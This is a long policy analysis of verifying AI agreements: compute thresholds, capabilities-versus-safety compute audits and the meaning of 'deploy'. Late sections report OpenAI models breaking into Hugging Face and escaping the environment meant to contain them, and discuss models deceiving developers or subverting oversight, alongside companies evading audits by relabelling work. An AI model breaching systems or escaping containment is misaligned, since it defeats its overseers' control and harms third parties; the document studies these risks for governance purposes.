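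It is harder to say whether synthetic data and abandoned runs count. The European Commission counts the computing used to generate synthetic data that isn't public, including discarded samples, so if a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. It doesn't count experiments that only taught the researchers something. If the abandoned runs were of that kind, the total in the invented example would be 1.33 × 10^26 under the Commission's rules. The company could reduce it to 1.13 × 10^26 by publishing its synthetic data, because publicly available data is exempt. SB 53's list mentions neither synthetic data nor abandoned runs. The draft treaty would treat a large search for the best training settings, which involves many trial runs, as a training run in itself, even though much of that work is exploratory research that the Commission excludes.

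Inspectors can settle many of these cases with logs. If the parties have sealed a hash of each saved model, inspectors can start from the finished model and trace it back through every job that contributed to its parameters. They could then tell a restarted run from a new one. They could also tell whether a company had reused weights from an abandoned run, in which case the Commission would count the computing used to train them.

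Suppose a company tried ten recipes for synthetic data and kept the output of one. It could call the other nine failed experiments, which the Commission excludes from training compute, or discarded samples, which the Commission counts. The logs would look the same either way. Only a plan written beforehand, or the people who wrote it, could show which description is accurate, and even those people might not have considered the question.

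### Fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, often for a narrower job. Fine-tuning by a different company is the difficult case. The European Commission regards that company as the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the company can't find out or estimate that amount, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold instead.

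This seems to leave a gap. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 operations to train, just under the EU's 10^25 threshold, and a second company adds 2.9 × 10^24. The total is now 1.19 × 10^25. But the second company's share is below the one-third threshold, and the first company had nothing to do with the extra training, so by the guidelines' arithmetic neither has the additional duties. The Commission calls the one-third test "indicative" and can designate a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative, but it would first have to learn of the case.

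A separate limit for fine-tuning creates a different problem, because several companies could fine-tune the same model in turn, each using less computation than the limit. For example, SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

If Anyone Builds It counts any training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training, which is subject to the lower limit of 10^23. A party therefore couldn't continue training an old frontier model and claim the tenfold larger allowance for new models. To apply this rule, a verifier would have to know which models existed when the treaty took effect. The parties could seal hashes of them all that day.

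In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. The European Commission does not count the computing that trained the larger model toward the smaller model's total. The smaller model might need only 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU threshold, and still gain much of the ability of a larger model that took 1.48 × 10^26. The Commission also says that techniques such as distillation make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so it interprets "model" broadly. On a broad reading, a company's distilled version of its own model would remain subject to the larger model's duties however little computing its own training took, but a rival's imitation of the same model would not.

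Inspectors can find fairly good evidence of distillation when one company owns both the parent and student models, because they can match the student's training data against the parent's stored outputs. If the student's developer bought those outputs as an ordinary customer, inspectors would also need the seller's account records. In either case, they could calculate the student's total training compute with and without the parent's, but they couldn't determine from the records which total the parties meant.

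### Runs split across sites or companies

Eight of the smaller sites that worry Scher and Thiergart, with 5,000 chips each, could together match the hypothetical company's 40,000 chips, while each performed only about 10^25 operations. All eight would comply with a limit that applies to each site, but a limit that applies to the model would count their operations together, however far apart they are. The EU, California and the draft treaty all apply their limits to the model or the training process. This is surely the better choice, but it requires inspectors to find every part of a training run and add up the operations.

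Sites that train one model together have to exchange updates to its parameters, so network taps could help inspectors distinguish one shared run from eight unrelated ones. Inspectors who can't see that traffic have to rely on how much computing each site has left unexplained. A run of 10^26 operations on the invented company's chips, at the same utilisation, takes 2.9 million chip-days. Ten sites with 300,000 unexplained chip-days each could have supplied that, so an agreement has to specify whose unexplained chip-days inspectors should add together.

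*If Anyone Builds It* proposes that states declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in one place, if fast links connect them, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". Inspectors can check the first two conditions by looking at the hardware, but the third depends on what the chips are doing, so two distant sites could quickly become one cluster.

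When the pieces belong to different companies, the main difficulty is what Daley calls "an accounting and attribution problem". Suppose one company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and sells the weights to another, which adds 5 × 10^25. Each company can show from its own records that it stayed below 10^26. Under the European Commission's rules, the second company becomes the provider because it added more than a third of the original amount, and its total of 1.4 × 10^26 includes the computing behind the weights it bought. Inspectors could confirm the link by comparing a hash of the weights sold with a hash of the weights the second company started from. For joint projects, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, but it decides case by case.

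Under a treaty, the two companies may also be in different countries. Even if the evidence were complete and the parties agreed on the total, they would still need a rule for deciding which state had exceeded its limit.

### Computing spent at inference

Reinforcement learning blurs the line between training and inference because the model has to run to produce the attempts it learns from. Suppose that of the invented company's 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, 2.4 × 10^25 were used to generate attempts and 0.6 × 10^25 to update the parameters. If only the updates count as training, the company's total is 8.9 × 10^25 operations and it has complied.

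The European Commission's general rule is to count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities, which would include the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. SB 53's reference to reinforcement learning most naturally includes them too. But a definition based on what chips physically do might exclude them. Kimpson's current-reading detector, for example, counted a stretch as training only if it contained a complete optimiser step, and chips used only to generate attempts never perform one. Software logs would show how much computing went to each activity, so a verifier could apply either definition.

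After release, a model can also use computing to reason at length before it answers. None of the three texts counts this towards a training limit. *If Anyone Builds It* excludes methods that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting, from its definition of the methods used to create frontier models, although inspectors would still monitor the clusters where such a model ran. A verifier could measure the total computing a site uses for inference. To limit how much a model may use on one task, the parties would have to define a task, which is difficult when a thousand copies of the model divide a project among themselves.

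### Does the number still track what matters?

Even a perfect count of operations is only a proxy for the capabilities that worry governments. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and chose it partly because providers can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that can do little besides transcribe speech. It does not count as general-purpose, although its training compute is ten times the indicative threshold for general-purpose models.

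Critics in 2025 and 2026 have raised several complaints of varying seriousness. One is that the threshold is out of date. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's 10^25 threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and governments. Austria's regulator had already put Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10^25, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. A limit meant for a handful of frontier models could soon cover many that are far from the frontier. That would waste inspectors' time, but the parties can fix it by raising the threshold.

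A compute threshold has a more serious problem if dangerous models fall below it. Daley argues that better algorithms could let a compliant run produce what the threshold was meant to prevent, and that reasoning at inference can add capabilities without a new training run. Distillation has a similar effect. Daley gives no measurements of how far this has gone, but the mechanisms are real enough that a fixed limit will probably become less informative each year.

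Outsiders disagree about which models exceed the existing thresholds. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes 10^26 operations as several orders of magnitude beyond current models, but if the Austrian estimate is right, training Llama 3 405B took more than a third of that. Developers of closed models have generally not published exact compute figures, which makes it hard to test how well compute predicts capability and is also a reason to give inspectors the logs.

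Daley nevertheless defends training compute as something to verify in the near term. A large frontier run is "a reasonably visible industrial event" that needs chips, power and coordination, and it leaves evidence before the model is finished. A warning is much more useful then than after someone has copied the model. Capability tests are closer to what governments care about, but they can't be run until there is a model to test. This is a good argument for using a compute threshold to decide which runs deserve a closer look, but a weaker one for treating every run below the threshold as safe.

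The obvious fix is to keep updating the limit. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission must adjust the EU threshold when technology requires it. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* quotes a duty to recommend updates to the definition every year, starting by January 1, 2027. *If Anyone Builds It* would let the head of its agency change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the agency's council agreed to keep it. Any such power needs a rule for runs already under way, since a run that was legal when it started might break a new limit halfway through.

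Lowering the limit also weakens Daley's defence of it. Suppose algorithms improve so that the same capability needs half as many operations each year. After three years, the parties would have to cut a limit of 10^26 to 1.25 × 10^25 to prevent the same model. A run at the new limit would take about 6,000 of the invented company's chips 60 days, instead of 48,000 chips for the same time at the old one. Inspectors would have to watch many more sites, and a run of that size would be much easier to hide among ordinary work.

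## Terms of purpose: which computing counts as capabilities research

Inspectors can know how many chip-hours a company used and still disagree about what it used them for. The specimen clause forbids a party to "devote most of its compute to capabilities research". The UN Scientific Advisory Board says verifiers can check both the amount of compute and its allocation, now or soon. That is plausible if allocation means which data centre or customer got the chips, but metering helps little if it means what the work was for, because the same chips running the same code can be used for safety, product or capabilities work.

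### One experiment, two descriptions

Suppose a company runs a safety evaluation to find out whether its model produces insecure code. It writes 5,000 programming tasks and runs the model 100 times on each. Three months later, another team picks the best of the 500,000 answers and trains the next model on them, which makes it better at programming. When the evaluation ran, perhaps nobody at the company knew that the answers would become training data.

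Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, has a similar problem. A team looking for signs of deception might discover that many of the model's parameters hardly affect its answers, and engineers might use this to make training 10% cheaper. The company would then gain as much as it would from a capabilities project that achieved the same saving, even though the team's aim was safety.

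The purpose of customer use can also change afterward. When a customer pays for help with a program, the company is running a product, but if it later trains a model on the session, the same computing has also produced training data.

The parties could classify such work by its intention or by its effect. The company knows its intention when the work starts but can misstate it. The effect is harder to fake but may appear only months after the company has reported its figures. Many projects also have more than one aim. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, expects most research to mix safety and capabilities. It thinks a regulator would find the line very difficult to draw, partly because the company knows more than the regulator and partly because the distinction itself is ambiguous.

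### What "pacing" means

Much of the current interest in this line comes from proposals to "pace" AI. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter does not define "pace". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, TheZvi praises the letter's wording, including the choice of "pacing" over "pause" or "slowdown", because it allowed people who disagreed about the risks to sign.

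Later definitions of the word differ. The AI Futures Project took it to mean moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), written for the same group, defines it as intervening to delay the development of AIs of a given capability level.

Not every version of pacing requires slower progress. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan think that with the right preparation, capabilities might progress faster than they do today while the risks of automated AI research stay manageable. Their think tank, the Institute for Progress, would steer resources away from the riskiest research only if automated research crossed a specified danger threshold. If that rule worked as well as Fist and Khan hope, it would count as pacing under their definition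 but perhaps as the opposite under Lifland's.

The law firm Holland & Knight uses "pacing" more narrowly still. Its *AI Pacing Agreements* describes coordinated commitments among AI companies to slow capability development until safety research catches up. This adds an end point, but nobody can say when it will come. The firm warns that US antitrust law may treat such commitments as agreements between competitors to restrict output. A company that cut its capabilities research on its own initiative would be pacing in Lifland's sense without having made a pacing agreement. ChinaTalk counts limits on compute as pacing but not a delay before a model's public release, because a delay doesn't slow the growth of capabilities.

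Lifland's definition would be hard to apply in practice because inspectors would have to know how capable the most advanced models are. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still prefers "pacing" to "pause". According to TheZvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published the improvement in its pre-training perplexity over time and proposed using this measure for pacing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. Two inspectors with the same model and the same test text should get the same result, but pre-training perplexity would not reflect abilities that a model gains later through reinforcement learning.

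### From a log to a published percentage

The other approach is to measure what goes into AI development. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 17, 2026) gives a detailed proposal for doing this. A company would regularly publish a compute allocation disclosure, which an outside auditor would check, and would then shift compute from capabilities research to other uses. The disclosure by itself would not slow AI development, but it would let a company that claims to be slowing down prove it.

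The company would start by logging every workload, with its chip-hours, chip type, time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log would also include the code, the datasets, and links to any AI agent that launched the job and any further jobs it started. For inference, the log would record the model, the tokens processed and whether the work feeds into training. It would also include the transcript, unless the company had promised not to retain it. In the insecure-code evaluation example, the log would show that the 500,000 answers fed into training if someone updated the entry when the second team reused them.

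The next step is to convert chip hours to a common unit, such as the hours an Nvidia H100 would need, because a new chip can do far more work in an hour than an old one. The result depends on the conversion rate. Suppose a company spends 60,000 hours of old chips on customers and 40,000 hours of new chips on capabilities research. If one new chip counts as two old ones, capabilities research takes 57% of the compute. If it counts as three, the share is 67%. Both rates could be defensible, since the advantage of a new chip varies with the task. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish their rates, which would at least let outsiders redo the calculation.

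AI and human reviewers would then classify the work. Capabilities research would include experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and any internal inference that supports these activities. The company would also estimate its idle compute, such as spare machines and new racks not yet in use, so that the report covered all its chips.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two invented disclosures, one before reallocation and one after.

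| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, not fed back into training | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, fed back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean (2026) count customer use that feeds back into training as capabilities compute, so their capabilities total falls from 66% to 20%. The example is ambiguous because the version on their group's blog, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describes the 2% as part of the 19%, but the "before" figures add up to 100% only if the two are separate.

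Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid acceleration driven by AI systems improving AI) by a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

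A company can also cut the share of its compute that goes to capabilities research without cutting the amount. If the company in the example expanded its total compute to 3.3 times its current level while cutting its capabilities share from 66% to 20%, it would do as much capabilities computing as before. Lifland argues that nearly every pacing proposal requires verifiers to check a company's inventory of compute as well as its allocation, and this possibility is one good reason to check both.

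### Who would believe the figures

Dean and Larsen suggest a public report every two weeks. It would include the auditing method, an estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and descriptions of about 30 non-capabilities projects chosen at random. Companies could first publish it as part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later through a channel with real liability, such as their financial disclosures.

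The SB 53 framework might not carry much weight. TheZvi points out that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy, and takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and another "for real". Public reports are also hard to check from outside. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims in 16 public documents from 12 AI developers and found only 21% directly verifiable from the information released with them. A bare list of percentages would probably be no easier to check, so the proposal depends on an auditor with access to the logs.

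Evaluators already embedded in companies might help the auditor confirm declared uses, but Lifland also wants the auditor to rule out undeclared ones, which requires counting chips and searching for hidden sites.

Dean and Larsen acknowledge that executives could lie or that staff could conspire without the executives' knowledge. A company could also distort the figures without lying outright, by moving work outside the audited systems or describing it in favorable terms. Dean and Larsen hope that the risk of publishing a false statement would lead chief executives and boards to check their figures more carefully.

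They consider the basic method too weak for an actual slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This figure is a forecast for a proposed system. How much it matters also depends on what the 6% is a share of. If it is six percentage points of total compute, a company that reports 15% for capabilities could be using 21%, or two-fifths more than the cap allows. If it is 6% of the reported figure, the difference is less than one percentage point.

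### What a sample of 30 projects can find

The random sample is the easiest part of the proposal to test on paper. An auditor would draw projects in proportion to their compute, so that a project with twice as much would be twice as likely to be drawn. Suppose that a fraction *m* of the compute declared as non-capabilities really belongs to capabilities research, and that reviewers recognise such a project with probability *r* when they see it. If each draw and each review is independent, the formula for spot-checking sealed records gives the chance of catching at least one in *n* draws, with *m* × *r* in place of the fraction of false records:

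> 1 − (1 − *m* × *r*)^*n*

With 30 draws, this gives:

| Share misclassified | Reviewers always recognise it | Reviewers recognise it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 79% |
| 2% | 45% | 26% |

The sample is therefore good for finding widespread misclassification but likely to miss small amounts. Regular reports would help. If 2% stayed misclassified and reviewers recognised it half the time, four reports over eight weeks would raise the chance of detection from 26% to 70%.

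That improvement assumes that reviewers judge a project afresh each time they draw it. If all the misclassified compute belongs to one project with a convincing cover story, they may draw it repeatedly and believe the story every time. In the 10% case, if reviewers had a 50% chance of recognising that project however often they drew it, they would catch it only 48% of the time. Drawing more projects won't solve this problem, but reviewers who understand the research better might.

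The absolute amounts are reassuringly small, though. In the "after" disclosure, non-capabilities research takes 11% of the company's compute, so misclassifying a tenth of it would add only 1.1 percentage points to the real capabilities share. To hide five points this way, the company would have to misclassify 45% of this research, and even reviewers who recognised only half of the misclassified projects would almost certainly catch at least one, if their judgements were independent. A large deception would more likely involve compute declared as serving customers or not declared at all, and reviewing a sample of research projects can't detect either.

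Drawing projects by compute also favours large ones, which are not always the most important. A project that uses a thousandth of the category's compute has only a 3% chance of being drawn, but it might produce the idea that makes the next model much better. Auditors could reduce the risk of missing such a project by adding a few chosen by research topic.

A positive finding is harder to interpret. If honest reviewers would disagree about 10% of the compute, a sample of 30 draws would contain three disputed ones on average, even at a company that was trying to comply. Three out of 30 would also be an imprecise estimate of the disputed share, because it is consistent with anything from about 2% to 27%. The parties would be wise to examine more projects before calling such a result a breach.

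### Does the exact line matter?

Dean and Larsen concede that they have no "crisp definition" of capabilities compute and that there are many edge cases. They don't think this ruins the proposal. Their reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. Count computing as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety.
2. The internal work left outside the category then can't advance capabilities much.
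3. Moving a borderline project from one side to the other therefore makes little difference to the pace of progress.
4. So the parties don't need to agree on exactly where the line runs.

This is a clever answer because reviewers can judge the interpretability team's work by whether it could help build a better model, without having to decide whether the team was really interested in safety. For many projects, it will be obvious whether the work could help.

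The proposal's definition of capabilities research changes from one passage to another. Capabilities compute has "any" positive effect on capabilities, non-capabilities research has "minimal" side effects on them, and internal inference counts as safety work if it has no "significant" side effects on them. A project with a small but real benefit to capabilities could count as capabilities research under the first wording but not under the other two, so two inspectors who agreed on the size of the benefit could still classify the project differently.

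The second step also depends on predicting the results of research. If the interpretability team takes two years to find its way to make training cheaper, a reviewer in the first month could reasonably have put its work outside the category. Reclassifying the old compute would correct the record, but the company could still use the finding in every later training run.

Small side effects on capabilities can also add up. The AI Futures Project's August proposal assumed that safety research using 25% of a company's compute would advance capabilities as much as using another 5% on them directly. At the same ratio, the 11% in the "after" disclosure would be equivalent to about 2.2% of compute used directly on capabilities. Work chosen for its minimal side effects should contribute less, but neither figure was measured.

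Even if the argument is right about risk, it doesn't settle whether a company has complied. A company that reports 14% of its compute as capabilities research under a 15% cap is in breach if reviewers reclassify another 2% as capabilities research, however little that work contributes to the next model. The problem nearly disappears under a looser rule. The specimen clause forbids a party to devote "most" of its compute to capabilities research, which presumably means more than half. The company in the "before" disclosure is over that limit at 66%, while in the "after" disclosure, counting all research as capabilities research would bring the total to only 31%. Neither verdict depends on the disputed projects, provided the other categories are accurate. The parties can tolerate a vague term if they set the limit far enough from where companies operate.

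Much of the harm from a broad definition would fall on safety researchers. In the example, the capabilities research budget shrinks from 64% of compute to 19%. Suppose a project to make models follow instructions more reliably uses 3% of compute and counts as capabilities research because it also makes models more useful. Its share of that budget would rise from about a twentieth to nearly a sixth, and a company short of compute might cancel it to make room for another training experiment. Safety work with no apparent benefit to capabilities could get more compute, since the budget for non-capabilities research nearly triples, but some of the most useful safety research may also make models better.

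The cap also gives companies a reason to relabel work, because every chip-hour relabelled as "non-capabilities" frees one for training. Researchers who want to save a project from cancellation would have the same incentive as executives who want to evade the cap, and the researchers may sincerely believe that their work is mostly about safety. A narrower definition of capabilities research would protect more safety research but make relabelling easier.

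### Rules that need less of a line

The parties could avoid much of this problem by setting a hard cap on a company's total compute for research and development, which *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends as one of several layers of restrictions. Inspectors would still have to distinguish research from serving customers, but not safety research from capabilities research. However, all safety research would then compete with capabilities work for the same compute allowance.

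A minimum for safety research would protect it only if someone can say what qualifies. Two days after the reallocation proposal appeared, ptd (2026) replied with a milder one in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*. Companies would commit 25% of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results into one score and puts GPT-6 Astra at 169. ptd admits that this falls far short of the stricter plans but thinks companies might agree to it. The work on following instructions could reasonably count both towards this minimum and against Dean and Larsen's capabilities cap, so a company subject to both rules might honestly report the same project as safety research under one and capabilities research under the other.

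In August the AI Futures Project suggested replacing the judgement about safety with a requirement to publish. A company would have to spend a minimum share of its compute on research whose code and results it makes public, with limited exceptions. If it used that compute for capabilities research, it would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. The minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if all of it went to capabilities, and could later rise to 25%. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published the work, which is much easier than deciding what the work was for. However, researchers might avoid using the company's production code because they would have to reveal it, and their results might then be less relevant to the company's models.

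The same proposal would require companies to use a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 70%, to serve outside customers. A minimum of 100% would amount to a pause, because any compute not serving customers would have to sit idle. To keep customer use from turning into research, companies would agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside. This resolves the hard case of the customer's programming session, because inspectors would not have to decide whether the session counts as research if the company cannot train on its data.

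None of these rules is enough by itself against a determined state. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, which considers possible US-China rules, predicts that checking only aggregate figures, such as the split between training and inference, will not be enough. On domestic enforcement, readers commenting on the AI Futures Project's August proposal objected that no US statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, and that a company that admits auditors voluntarily can restrict their access once their findings would slow it down. The same objection applies to the November disclosures while they remain voluntary.

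A minimum for customers also requires the parties to define who counts as a customer. If a developer provides a model to a firm it partly owns, and that firm's engineers use it to write AI software, the logs can show which account received every token but not whether the parties meant that account to count as external.

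## Terms of release: when a model counts as deployed

Whether an account belongs to an outsider also affects which day counts as the deployment date, and many duties depend on that date. The specimen clause forbids a party from deploying a frontier model without robust controls, so the controls must be ready by then. If the parties disagree about the date, they can't tell whether the controls came too late, even if they agree about the controls themselves.

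### One model, six possible dates

Suppose a company promises to publish a safety report before it deploys its next model, and publishes the report on May 10. The model reaches more people in stages, and each stage fits one meaning of "deploy".

| Meaning of "deploy" | What happened | Date | Report of May 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use | Engineers began testing the finished model | January 11 | 119 days late |
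| Use by staff | Programmers across the company began working with it | February 1 | 98 days late |
| Access for selected partners | Twelve other companies received accounts | March 15 | 56 days late |
| Public preview | Anyone could try it free, under the label "experimental" | April 20 | 20 days late |
| General sale | The company dropped the label and began charging | June 1 | 22 days early |
| Publication of weights | Anyone could download the model | October 1 | 144 days early |

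Two of these readings make little sense for this promise. If "deploy" meant any use, the company could never publish its safety report in time, because the report needs test results and a test is a use. If it meant publishing the weights, a company that never published them would never owe a report. The other four readings are reasonable, and their dates span four months.

Gaps of that length are normal. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release, and cites METR's estimate that companies' best internal models are about two months ahead of their public ones.

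Limited access is especially hard to classify because it can also be a safeguard. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety framework lists a trusted access programme among the possible safeguards for a high-risk model. In the invented example, the twelve partner accounts could be evidence either that the company had deployed the model or that it was holding the model back.

### The "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

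On March 25, 2025, Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental for free, without publishing a safety report. Google's head of product for Gemini said on April 3 that the company had not published a model card (a short safety report) because it considered the release "experimental", according to *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that Google published a six-page model card three weeks after the release and a longer report in late June.

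Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. In August 2025, a group of 63 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking them. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which they signed, rejects the "experimental" label and argues that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". It asks Google to adopt a definition that counts public access as deployment.

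Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments. In a statement quoted by TIME, the company said Gemini 2.5 had undergone "rigorous safety checks", including checks by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers. The statement did not address when the model had been deployed.

The critics have the better argument about the word "deployed", because a label doesn't change who can use a model or what they can do with it. But this doesn't prove a breach. In the passages the letter quotes, the commitments require tests "before deploying" and "public transparency" about those tests, but set no deadline for the report. The letter itself asks Google to set a timeline for future reports. Google could accept March 25 as the deployment date and still claim to have complied, if the required tests came first. An inspector would need the dates of those tests to check this,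 and neither the letter nor Google's reply gives them.

A company can also avoid a reporting duty by relabeling the model itself. Nolan also reports that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model".

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the conditions for release

Both sides in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute accepted that OpenAI had released the model on February 5, 2026, but they disagreed about which safeguards had to be in place by then. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so an unclear phrase in a company document could now lead to a fine.

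OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats the model as "High" in cybersecurity, the first time the company had done so at a launch. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity benchmarks.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that a High rating for cyber capability also required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that its framework requires them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods,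 which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

Even if OpenAI was right about its framework, someone still had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. In its system card, OpenAI also describes the new model as capable of "long-running tasks". That doesn't prove the model could work unsupervised for days, but two inspectors could easily disagree about where long-running work becomes long-range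 autonomy.

OpenAI took the precaution of assuming that the model had a cyber capability it couldn't confirm, but it didn't do the same for autonomy, which it couldn't definitively measure. The tests gave it some reason to treat the two differently, since the model passed the cyber thresholds and, according to OpenAI, showed no long-range autonomy. An agreement that requires safeguards only when two conditions hold should specify what happens if one of them is uncertain.

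SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, with reasons, so it matters whether OpenAI's clarification changed the framework or only explained what it had always meant. If the clarification narrowed the requirement, OpenAI had released the model while the old wording still applied. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

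### How California and the EU treat internal use

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law as enacted, defines "deploy" as giving a third party the ability to use, copy or modify a frontier model, or to build it into other software. Use by the developer's own staff therefore isn't deployment, and neither is giving a third party access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model.

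In the invented example, the company deployed its model on March 15 if the twelve partners used it for their own business, or on April 20 if they were mainly testing it. Because of the exclusion, the date again depends on the partners' purpose, which may be mixed. A partner might use the model to write software all week and send a list of faults every Friday. Inspectors could look at the contract, the fees and the amount of use, but would still have to decide which purpose was primary.

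SB 53 regulates internal use separately. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must also review its safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company, and send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its internal risk assessments, normally every three months. This is sensible because internal use is regulated however "deploy" is defined. But "extensively" is undefined, so the parties could still dispute whether the review was due on February 1.

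The EU's AI Act uses several terms for deployment. A "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system (a model together with the software that lets people use it) under their own authority. "Placing on the market" means first making a system or model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, including the provider's own use. The distinction between systems and models matters because the Act's scope covers systems that a provider puts into service, but mentions general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market.

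Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment, and examines two ways in which it might. One is to read "placing on the market" broadly enough to include use in the provider's own business. This strains the ordinary meaning of the phrase and leaves little difference between it and "putting into service". Pistillo finds the other route more persuasive:

1. To be useful inside a company, a model usually needs access to code, tools and data, so the company builds it into a system.
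2. When staff start using that system, the company has put it into service for its own use.
3. A recital (an explanatory passage) in the Act treats a model as placed on the market once its provider puts it into service inside the provider's own system.
4. The provider's duties for the model then apply, even though no outsider has used it.

The same recital also supports the opposite view, because it exempts a provider's own model when used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for third parties and don't affect people's rights. Other provisions exclude models used for research before they reach the market and systems built solely for scientific research. The European Commission likewise counts internal use as placing a model on the market when the process is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. Its interpretation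 isn't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative one.

If the company's EU staff used the model on February 1 to run its customer service, the Commission would probably consider the model placed on the market. If they used it to write training code for the next model, inspectors could disagree about whether this was essential to a future product or was research. Pistillo is particularly concerned about this use of AI to build better AI.

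### Is "internal" a sound boundary?

Definitions of internal deployment also differ on who counts as an insider. Pistillo cites Meta's definition, which covers only models available exclusively to Meta's own staff, and another that allows for a few outside experts. METR's researchers at Anthropic have company laptops but are not Anthropic employees, so they would be outsiders under a definition like Meta's and could be insiders under the other.

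A more serious weakness of these definitions is that they depend on who can use the model, not on what the model can reach. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had almost certainly not deployed them there under SB 53's definition, because it had not offered them to Hugging Face for use. Of the six meanings in the table, only "any use" clearly covers what happened.

Critics argued that OpenAI's own framework applied anyway. Fortune (2026) quotes Calvin as saying that "this internally deployed model" appeared to have met the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires safeguards before development can continue. The Midas Project's founder thought a plain reading supported this. Such a duty depends on the model's rating, which the company assigns itself, rather than on a deployment date.

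SB 53's incident rules might not have applied either. Most of its definitions of a "critical safety incident" require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another company that injured nobody would count only if it met those conditions.

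Whether the line between internal and external use is a good boundary depends on what the parties fear. If they want to stop criminals from misusing a model, it makes sense to ask who has access, and the first day of staff use may not matter much. The boundary works badly if they fear that a model will act on its own or speed up the development of its successor, because neither requires an outside user.

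For those risks, inspectors would need to know which networks a model can reach, which passwords it holds and what code it can change. The company's declared settings aren't enough, because the models in the July case got out of the environment meant to contain them. Inspectors would also want logs of the traffic that left that environment.

### What a verifier can check

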